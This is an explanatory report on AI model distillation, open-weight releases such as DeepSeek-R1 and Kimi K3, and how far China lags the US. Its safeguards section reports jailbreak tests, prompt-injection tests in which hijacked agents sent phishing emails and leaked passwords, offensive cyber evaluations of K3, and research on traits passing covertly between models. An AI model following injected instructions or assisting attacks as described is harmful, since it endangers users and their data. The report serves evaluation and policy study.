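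At the institute's 3.25 months per doubling, Ho's guess works out to five to eight months if "several" means three to six. That fits the institute's answer, but both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho doubts that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs tenfold, so he also doubts that it could fully make up for a tenfold shortage.

### The dispute over distillation's share

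Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times reports his estimate alongside a current lag of three to six months, which would mean that distillation shortens the lag by slightly less than that. This would be a cut of almost half, close to the Institute for Progress's figure of half.

Anthropic has suggested that America could lead by 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in its chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies. Its estimate also combines their effects, so we can't tell from it how much either one would add to the lead alone.

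Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in February 2026, thought the amount of Claude's output that MiniMax and Moonshot had allegedly collected was enough to matter. But he did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese labs' post-training results, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect in months. Anthropic has since reported far larger campaigns, but his doubt about converting exchanges into months still applies.

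Lambert also points out that a lab with money but no way to buy enough chips can pay for a rival's answers instead, and American chips generate them. Getting accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. This supports counting distillation as extra compute, though that compute can only produce text and cannot train the lab's own model.

Others think distillation accounts for only a small share of Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* accepts that text from frontier models gives a new reasoning model an efficient start, especially if a developer adds it well before the end of training. But it argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to American models would not slow that progress much. In War on the Rocks, Ryan Fedasiuk also argues that distillation explains less than people suppose, and Toner told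 the Senate something similar.

Some of this disagreement arises because the sources consider different hypotheticals. The Institute for Progress compares today's China with one that never distilled. The Zyphra post is about what would happen if access stopped now. A lab that loses access to Claude keeps the answers it has collected and the models it trained on them. It can also turn to open-weight models or human experts. Distillation could therefore have put China half a year ahead of where it would otherwise be, even if a ban imposed today would set it back by less than that.

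The benefit also varies by skill. CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can choose which skills to copy. Chinese developers have mostly chosen programming and long tasks that use tools, and ChinaTalk observes that they are also closest to the American frontier in these skills. Copying could explain this, but so could the labs' own reinforcement learning. They would have put a lot of it into programming anyway, because programs can check code automatically and customers pay for coding assistants.

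ByteDance may come to offer a cleaner comparison, as a strong Chinese lab that doesn't distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling any models except its own. If ByteDance's models kept pace with Alibaba's and Moonshot's for a year or so, the case that distillation has a large effect would look weaker. But ByteDance is richer than most of its Chinese rivals, and could be using more compute to make up for not distilling their models or anyone else's.

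### The test in autumn 2026

In August 2026 the American companies learned of a trick that gave Chinese firms access to their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to stop it and tightened their defences in other ways. Hindustan Times reports early evidence from Anthropic that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. These measures come close to an experiment on how much distillation helps Chinese labs. If it really halved the gap that would otherwise exist, those labs should eventually fall further behind.

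Reuters reported delays at both Z.ai and Moonshot. Tom's Hardware relayed that Z.ai had pushed back its release schedule and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with American companies' efforts to hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

But Z.ai's delay is poor evidence about distillation, because the reported cause was a shortage of advanced chips. The American government had just tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. So the labs lost much of their access to both American models and American chips within a few months.

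The effect of the chip rules would probably appear first, even if distillation mattered more in the long run. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute to remote access. Losing all of it would leave about three-quarters, a reduction of about 0.4 of a doubling. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would eventually add only about 1.3 months to the lag. But the rules can set a particular lab back much more, and much sooner, if it planned to use rented machines for its next big training run. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A lab that loses a cluster like that must stop and find another, while a lab that loses access to Claude can carry on for months with the data it has.

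The two restrictions also affect each other. A lab needs chips to turn collected answers into a better model, so a chip shortage makes the answers it already has less useful. A lab that can no longer collect answers has to generate more training text on its own chips, which are also in short supply. Adding separate estimates of their effects could therefore give the wrong total, even if each estimate were correct.

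Not enough time has passed to judge the defences, either. Even if a follower stops improving, its lag can grow by only one month per month. Defences that took effect between August and October could have added at most two to four months by early December. If they only halved the speed of Chinese progress, they would have added one or two months, which is less than the usual difference between two measures of the lag. Most of the answers used to train the newest Chinese models may also have been collected before the defences improved. Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't prove that the defences failed.

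The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is also a projection. The 65 and 47 points come from an index that had recently changed its tests, partly in ways that disadvantaged Chinese models. In September, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind the best closed one on the older version of the index. Some of the apparent widening of the gap since then comes from the new tests, and some from a large jump by the American labs.

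Differences between the Chinese labs may eventually help to separate the two causes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rules should matter less to it than the loss of Claude's reasoning, although changing chips can also cause delays. ByteDance has given up outside distillation but rents Nvidia chips abroad, so it is more exposed to the chip rules. If DeepSeek falls behind during 2027 and ByteDance doesn't, distillation will look more important than it does now. If only ByteDance falls behind, Z.ai's explanation for its own delay will look right for the rest of the industry.

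## Does publishing a copy speed up AI everywhere?

People who say that open release speeds up AI may mean that it gives more people access to an existing capability, that it leads to a new, more capable model sooner, or that it changes how much developers invest, because a free model competes with the ones they sell. Publication almost certainly widens access, though sometimes by less than headlines suggest. Its effects on progress and investment are much less certain, and they may work against each other. For example, a release may show leading developers a new method but also reduce the revenue they need to exploit it.

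### Why openness could help or hinder progress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the economics of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most AI research was public. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so publishing it lets more people apply it straight away. Over a longer period, however, a company that can't keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and has less reason to pay for research.

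Bostrom also gives reasons why companies would keep investing. Copying takes time, and the originator can profit in the meantime. A company may give away one product to sell another, as software firms do when they charge for support. It also needs its own researchers to understand what others publish, and good researchers like employers who let them publish. Openness also saves laboratories from repeating each other's work. He concludes that a general rule requiring openness could speed up or slow down progress, while one developer's voluntary decision to publish would plausibly speed it up. He thinks a speedup is more likely from publishing theory or production methods than from releasing a product that competes with commercial ones. A release such as R1 does both, since it includes a paper explaining a method and finished weights that people can use in place of OpenAI's product.

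Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and he worried more that it would make the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors. A leader who needs six months to build and test a safety mechanism may then be unable to take that long. Bostrom was writing about code and ideas, and a follower who has those must still pay for training. Published weights also contain the results of training. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are followers themselves, so their releases lift other developers only to the level those two have reached.

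A capability can also spread without the leader losing its lead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain. They write a model's performance p as:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts money into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Gains like this lower the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

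Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train and training efficiency doubles every year. A developer with $25 million can afford it after two years. By then the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $400 million at the start, so the leader still has a fourfold advantage. Publishing the weights gives the smaller developer the capability immediately, but doesn't help the leader unless the release reveals a method the leader lacked.

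Pilz and colleagues add that a performance advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a slightly better one is worth little. But where models compete directly, as in financial trading, a small advantage may be worth a lot. The threat open copies pose to the leaders' income therefore depends on how many customers have work that an older model can do well enough.

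### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, sell it or train other models on its outputs. Attempts to reproduce it began within days. Researchers at Berkeley used the R1-Zero method to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a number game for about $30. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, set out to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. In February it published about 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions. Like the later work at Microsoft and Nvidia, these projects reproduced only parts of R1. Rebuilding the whole model was unnecessary because its weights were free. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

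Other companies, including Baidu, also began to publish models. Less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

R1's effect on American prices is harder to judge. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 and gave its free users a reasoning model for the first time. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 can only have affected the terms of the release. A week later OpenAI began to show fuller summaries of the model's reasoning. That change looks more like a response to R1, which showed its reasoning in full.

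R1 probably did little to speed up the frontier. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, so it already knew that reasoning training worked. The leading labs may have picked up useful details from R1, such as the GRPO algorithm. Epoch AI finds that open models have stayed behind the frontier by a roughly constant lag, but the lag would look the same whether open release had sped up both open models and the frontier equally or had sped up neither.

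Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January, apparently because investors thought developers would need fewer chips. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, well above what they spent in 2024. By April 2026 Epoch AI was describing the American data-centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. The companies had mostly planned this spending before R1 was released, so R1 does not explain it, but the release clearly did not lead them to cut back.

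### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Comparable American models | o1 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $0.55 and $2.19 | $3 and $15 |
| Licence | Anyone may use, modify or distil it | Large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement |
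| Published with the weights | A paper and six smaller distilled models | A 47-page report and some of the code for running the model |

Moonshot AI acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead*, went too far. The Axios article reports that K3 beat both models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena. Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, reports that Artificial Analysis found K3 comparable to the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, while another tester, Vals AI, ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5.

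K3 is free to download, but it is also hard to run. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the file takes up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least two such servers. Few individuals or small companies own even one, so most people outside Moonshot who use K3 will rent it from a hosting company, which can set terms and close accounts much as Anthropic does. Nobody can stop a determined group with enough money from running it privately.

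Moonshot has kept some control over the hosting companies. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, any company that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under the Kimi K2 licence a year earlier, very large users only had to display the model's name.

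The arrangement makes commercial sense. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of compute. Publishing the weights let other companies use their own chips to serve the customers Moonshot was turning away, and the licence gives Moonshot a chance to charge for this. Unlike Bostrom's software firm, which gives away a program to sell support, Moonshot gives away its model partly because it can't get enough chips to serve every customer itself.

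The leaders could learn more from K3 than from an ordinary copy. Moonshot changed how the network handles long texts and how it passes information between layers, and it had each token use only 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, or 1.3 doublings. Estimates of China's lag imply that a doubling is worth 2.5 to 4.5 months, so a leader that had none of the improvements and adopted them all would gain three to six months. The true figure is probably far lower, because Moonshot is comparing K3 with its own model from a year earlier, and the American labs have spent that year finding improvements too, most of which they keep secret.

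A published model can also speed up research by doing some of it. Moonshot says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model efficiently on chips. Anyone who can run K3 can now use it for the same kind of work. This should help laboratories that had no model as good, but the leading laboratories were already using stronger models of their own.

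Competition among the followers seems to have intensified. Chen reports that Chinese companies were releasing models more often after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared in June, and that MiniMax was preparing a model nearly as large as K3. This fits Bostrom's expectation of a closer race. It is weaker evidence of faster progress, because a company under pressure can release models more often by improving each one less.

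### American products built on Chinese models

Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Cursor charged $2.50 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 and OpenAI $15. Cursor designed the test, so the scores may favor its model. Even so, using another company's weights let Cursor, which had never built a frontier base model, offer an alternative to two suppliers that were also its competitors.

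Cursor used the same Kimi base for Composer 2.5 in May. By then it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much compute, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Open copies are perhaps most likely to speed up the frontier in this way, by giving a company customers and experience before it joins the competition to build the best model. In Cursor's case, though, SpaceX's chips surely mattered more than Moonshot's weights.

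Other American companies have been less forthcoming. Users of SWE 1.5, a programming model from the San Francisco company Cognition, got responses naming Z.ai's GLM as its basis. According to Maruccia's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*, Z.ai suggested this was right and Cognition did not comment. Prominent American developers had made a run of such launches by July 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The best-documented products use models older than K3.

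It is difficult to put a number on the wider use of Chinese models, and the most quoted figures need care:

- Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads of open models worldwide in spring 2026, and Chinese teams made the six most used base models. These figures come from the largest model-sharing platform by way of a Chinese state broadcaster, as relayed in 24 Chasa's *Китайските модели с отворен код се интегрират дълбоко в реалната икономика* (2026). Downloads are a poor count of users, since one company's software may fetch the same file many times.
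- The Indian Express gives American businesses a share of 30% to 46% on platforms such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many different models. The wording seems to mean their share of all business use of Chinese open models, not the share of American business that goes to Chinese models. Epoch AI also warns that OpenRouter's figures make Chinese models look more popular than they are, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.
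- A better model doesn't always find more users. In late 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. In its first month it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in the same time, and under a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

Politics may now limit American use of Chinese open-weight models. Two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on the subject on 20 November 2026. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk. Cursor had made no firm promise, and it can consider the change partly because it will soon have its own model.

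### Could copies slow the frontier down?

One serious argument is that cheap copies will eventually slow progress. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that K3 turns frontier models into a commodity. He thinks that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1% or 2% is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. He seems to overstate the price gap, since Axios found K3 only 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8. But if most customers' work has the kind of ceiling Pilz and colleagues describe, they will stop paying extra for the best model well before a copy catches up with it.

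Suppose a new model costs $2 billion in research and brings in $500 million a month, after running costs, until a good free copy appears. A six-month lead earns the developer $3 billion, enough to pay for the next model, but a three-month lead earns only $1.5 billion, less than the research cost. Epoch AI notes that research costs are the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit, and a copier avoids those costs. If the leaders responded by doing less research, the followers would also suffer because they would have less to copy.

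The same calculation can instead give a leader a reason to release its next model sooner, because once its last model has a free competitor, it can charge a premium only for a better one. It can also sell a small, cheap model to customers who don't need the best, as American companies have done with some success. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's V3.1 at 35% lower cost. By April 2026 the cost comparison had shifted towards DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

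Axios argued that K3 threatened the American companies' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still working on stronger models. So far, the leading companies' behaviour after both releases gives little support to the idea that copies slow progress at the frontier. The danger would grow if the lag shrank to a few weeks, or if investors who now accept losses began to demand profits.

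People who sell closed models may also exaggerate the effects of open release. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". That would require developers to keep giving away their best models, and the record suggests they do so only while it suits them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, reports had said first that Meta's next model would be closed, and then that Meta planned to open some version of it eventually. Alibaba has also leaned towards closed models, and Moonshot has tightened its licence.

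A developer can't recall weights it has published, but it can withhold its next model, and at the current speed of progress the published weights soon fall behind. Open releases can therefore spread one level of capability permanently without guaranteeing that the next level will spread as fast, unless a government has its own reasons to pay for open models.

### Do the safeguards survive?

Developers of leading American models train them to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, but a copy may have neither protection. Less than two weeks after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with 50 common jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least some resistance.

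CAISI ran larger tests in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also ran the models as agents and hid hostile instructions in the material they read. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords.

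CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary presented these results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but that connection can't explain differences this large. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so its results don't reflect any filters in DeepSeek's online service. This is the right test for a published model, because people who download it don't have to install filters.

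Open release doesn't inevitably lead to weak safeguards, since the four American models CAISI tested included the open-weight gpt-oss, and copying doesn't seem to either. A copier who wants training data asks for useful answers and throws away refusals, so its model will learn few of the teacher's refusals. But the copier can add its own, as Chinese developers do on subjects that matter to their government. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. If Moonshot can train a model to be careful about politics in one language, it could presumably train one to be careful about malware, but it seems to have given this less priority.

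Research on smaller models supports the view that copying a model's skills doesn't reliably copy its good habits. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight ways of stopping a model from relying on misleading patterns in its training data, then distilled the corrected models into students. Many of the students relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. The corrections carried over best when teacher and student were similar in size. Adding data or starting the student from the teacher's weights also improved the results, but a copier who has access only to text can't use the weights and could only add data.

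For K3, the most important safeguards concern hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, but that it was much less skilled than the best models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

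K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two most capable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten, but the testers had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. A criminal may find a weaker model that attempts everything more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations.

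The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain K3's weakness at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as American officials allege, it would have collected few about advanced attacks, because the filters block them. Safeguards would then also protect a model's most dangerous skills from being copied. That is possible, but *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that K3 is also far behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Moonshot may instead have put less reinforcement learning into both subjects.

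### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose cats much more often than before.

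Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's trait, such as a preference for cats, comes from a small change to the original model's weights. Training another copy of the original to imitate anything the teacher writes pushes its weights in roughly the same direction. In an unrelated model, the weights have different functions, so training on the same text doesn't produce the trait. If so, Kimi could not acquire Claude's hidden traits from harmless text, although it could still learn any trait that was visible in Claude's answers.

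A later study by Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The trait passed on only when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

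Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree with part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They got the effect when training all the weights, and also between different models, where it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and how large the rise typically was in those cases.

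| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These were very small models, with between 160 million and about a billion parameters, and the trait was a preference for particular animals. The table doesn't show whether a frontier model would pass on a tendency to deceive or to refuse dangerous requests. But Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text, even after the researchers had filtered out references to those preferences. Ordinary text is much closer to what Chinese developers allegedly collect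 from Claude.

The results suggest that hidden traits are a bigger concern among the descendants of an open model than between Claude and Kimi. Everyone who adapts Kimi K2.5 starts from the same weights, so hidden traits would pass readily from one adapted version to another trained on its output. They would pass even more readily if the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which Tang and colleagues found to carry preferences more consistently than text does. Bostrom warned in 2017 that open development could leave many AI systems with the same flaw because they all came from one template. A company that builds on Kimi K2.5 directly inherits any flaws in its weights and may pass them on to other models it trains.

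## Can a country that copies overtake the leader?

Countries that copied a rival's strategic technology have usually narrowed the gap without getting ahead, though a few later took the lead with technology they developed themselves. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates how long the second country took to follow the first in six technologies that both Cold War superpowers considered important.

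| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | 1967 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | 1970 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | 1971 |
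| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | 2007 |

The 36 months for the hydrogen bomb seem to run from the first US test of a two-stage design in 1952 to the first Soviet test of one in November 1955. The dates for intercontinental missiles are probably deployment dates, since the Soviet Union was the first to fly one, in August 1957.

Bostrom concludes that the second country to develop a technology typically trails the first by a few months to a few years. He adds that espionage and published information often helped the second country, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to attempt it.

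The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but eight years later it overtook the Americans by launching the first satellite. Its rocket programme had begun by copying the German V-2. Soviet warheads were heavier than American ones, so the engineers had to build a bigger rocket, which was powerful enough to reach orbit. China also overtook France, testing an atomic bomb four years after it but a hydrogen bomb one year before. However, the Soviet lead in satellites lasted only four months, and France was itself a follower.

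### Two Soviet copies

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the leadership wanted one known to work, so the physicists tested their own design two years later. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It could hardly have saved more, because the timetable depended largely on how quickly the country could find uranium and make plutonium. An AI laboratory that learns a rival's method but lacks the chips to use it is in a similar position.

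The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber, was out of date almost as soon as it flew. The B-29 first flew in September 1942 and the copy in May 1947. Seven months later, the United States flew the B-47, a much faster jet bomber. But copying the B-29 had forced Soviet factories to learn to make new alloys, instruments and electronics. The bureau that designed the Tu-4 used that experience in its own aircraft, and in 1952 it flew the Tu-95, a long-range bomber that Russia still uses. With both the bomb and the bomber, the Soviet Union made a close copy first and followed it with an original design within six years.

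### Why weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that a follower can no longer catch up quickly by using the leader's research for free. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that followers can do this. Globalisation and better communications help knowledge to spread, but Gilli and Gilli argue that the growth in complexity cancels out the benefit.

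The article compares the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters. Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought, entered service in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship just under three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and it is still unclear whether the J-20 is as good. Two cases can't establish a trend, but the difference between them is large.

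One obstacle is that a modern weapon has to work almost perfectly. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Another obstacle is know-how that engineers have never written down. The Gillis, writing in War on the Rocks, quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

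The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many important military technologies are far easier to master than a stealth fighter, so the argument may not apply to them. AI seems to share features with both kinds of technology.

Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to jet engines. According to the AI Futures Project, only one company, in the Netherlands, has built machines that can print the finest circuits. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis which found that Huawei's chip production will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A follower can't close that gap in computing power by querying Claude.

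Unwritten know-how also matters in AI, as Meta's troubled attempt to copy GPT-3 showed. But a model can be useful without being nearly perfect. A student model that solves nine-tenths of the problems its teacher can solve may sell well at a lower price, while an engine that fails one time in ten is useless. Stolen weights also require no manufacturing, because a copy of the file works as well as the original. The Gillis' argument therefore applies well to chips, partly to training and hardly at all to stolen weights.

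### Learning from a teacher, and its limits

Distillation needs an existing teacher model. Hindustan Times reports that some experts therefore compare those who copy to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it.

A developer that copies a rival's model can discard the model's wrong answers and train only on the right ones, so the copy may end up more reliable than the original. It can also learn programming from one rival and mathematics from another, and produce a model that is better overall than either. But it can't collect examples of a skill that no existing model has. To develop such a skill, it needs its own reinforcement learning, its own data or a new idea. Epoch AI similarly concludes that a laboratory short of compute can use it more efficiently in several ways, but that only one of them, finding new methods faster than the leaders, gives it a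 chance of overtaking them.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI research team, Seed, that it would not rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that he was addressing one team, and that his statement was not reported as a companywide ban on all forms of distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* relays a more detailed Chinese account, in which Seed's rule against learning from competitors' models dates from 2023 and covers even open-weight models.

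Zhang's reasoning is close to the water-skier argument. In a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, relayed by Hindustan Times, he said distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to truly get ahead. Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation* cites a report in The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, that he also thought distillation interferes with real long-term breakthroughs. He asked the team to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals."

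ByteDance seems to have given up a lot by forbidding distillation. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that smaller Chinese laboratories have surpassed ByteDance's best models and that the policy caused intense debate inside the company. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind. ByteDance can afford to fall behind because it has other income, but a company like Moonshot may not survive several years of selling a worse model than its competitors.

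ByteDance may also have ruled out distillation to protect TikTok. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) relays a report by The Information in which two employees connected the policy to TikTok, saying that training on American models would invite more scrutiny from Washington. Pekingnology's account disputes this because the rule predates the dispute between governments over distillation. But Washington had been threatening TikTok since 2020, so ByteDance already had reason to be careful in 2023.

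If the rule is three years old, it has had some time to produce results, and so far its drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. ByteDance is therefore not yet evidence that a follower gets ahead by refusing to copy, though Zhang could still be right, since his claim is about the long term.

### Catching up first and leaping later

One reply to Zhang is that a company that copies now can still innovate later. Copying frees money and chips for the company's own ideas and gives its researchers a better model to start from. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later. The Tu-4 is a fair example, since the engineers who made the copy went on to design better aircraft.

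Epoch AI also mentions that being short of compute can be an advantage, because it gives a laboratory more reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of it. The leaders' training runs are many times larger, so a failed attempt wastes many times more compute, and they may prefer a method they know works. DeepSeek developed its memory-saving methods under this kind of pressure, much as the Soviet Union built a large rocket because its warheads were heavy.

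How much copying improves a follower's chances depends on how strongly the rate of discovery depends on research compute. Suppose that every unit of compute is equally likely to produce the next big idea, and that the leader has 16 units and the follower has one. If the follower spends half its unit on catching up, it has a 3% chance of finding the idea first (0.5 / 16.5). If copying did all the catching up, the follower could spend the whole unit on research, and its chance would be 6% (1 / 17). If compute instead has diminishing returns, so that the rate of discovery rises with its square root, the chances become 15% without copying and 20% with it. In both cases copying helps the follower, but the leader is still more likely to find the idea first.

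Major advances have tended to come from laboratories with more compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern transformer-based language model, discovered that performance improves predictably with size, and developed reasoning models. Some new methods save a larger share of the compute in bigger training runs, so the leader would gain more from them even if the follower found them first.

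A Chinese laboratory that overtook its American rivals would probably have to stop publishing to keep its lead, because the Americans borrow too and have more chips to exploit what they borrow.

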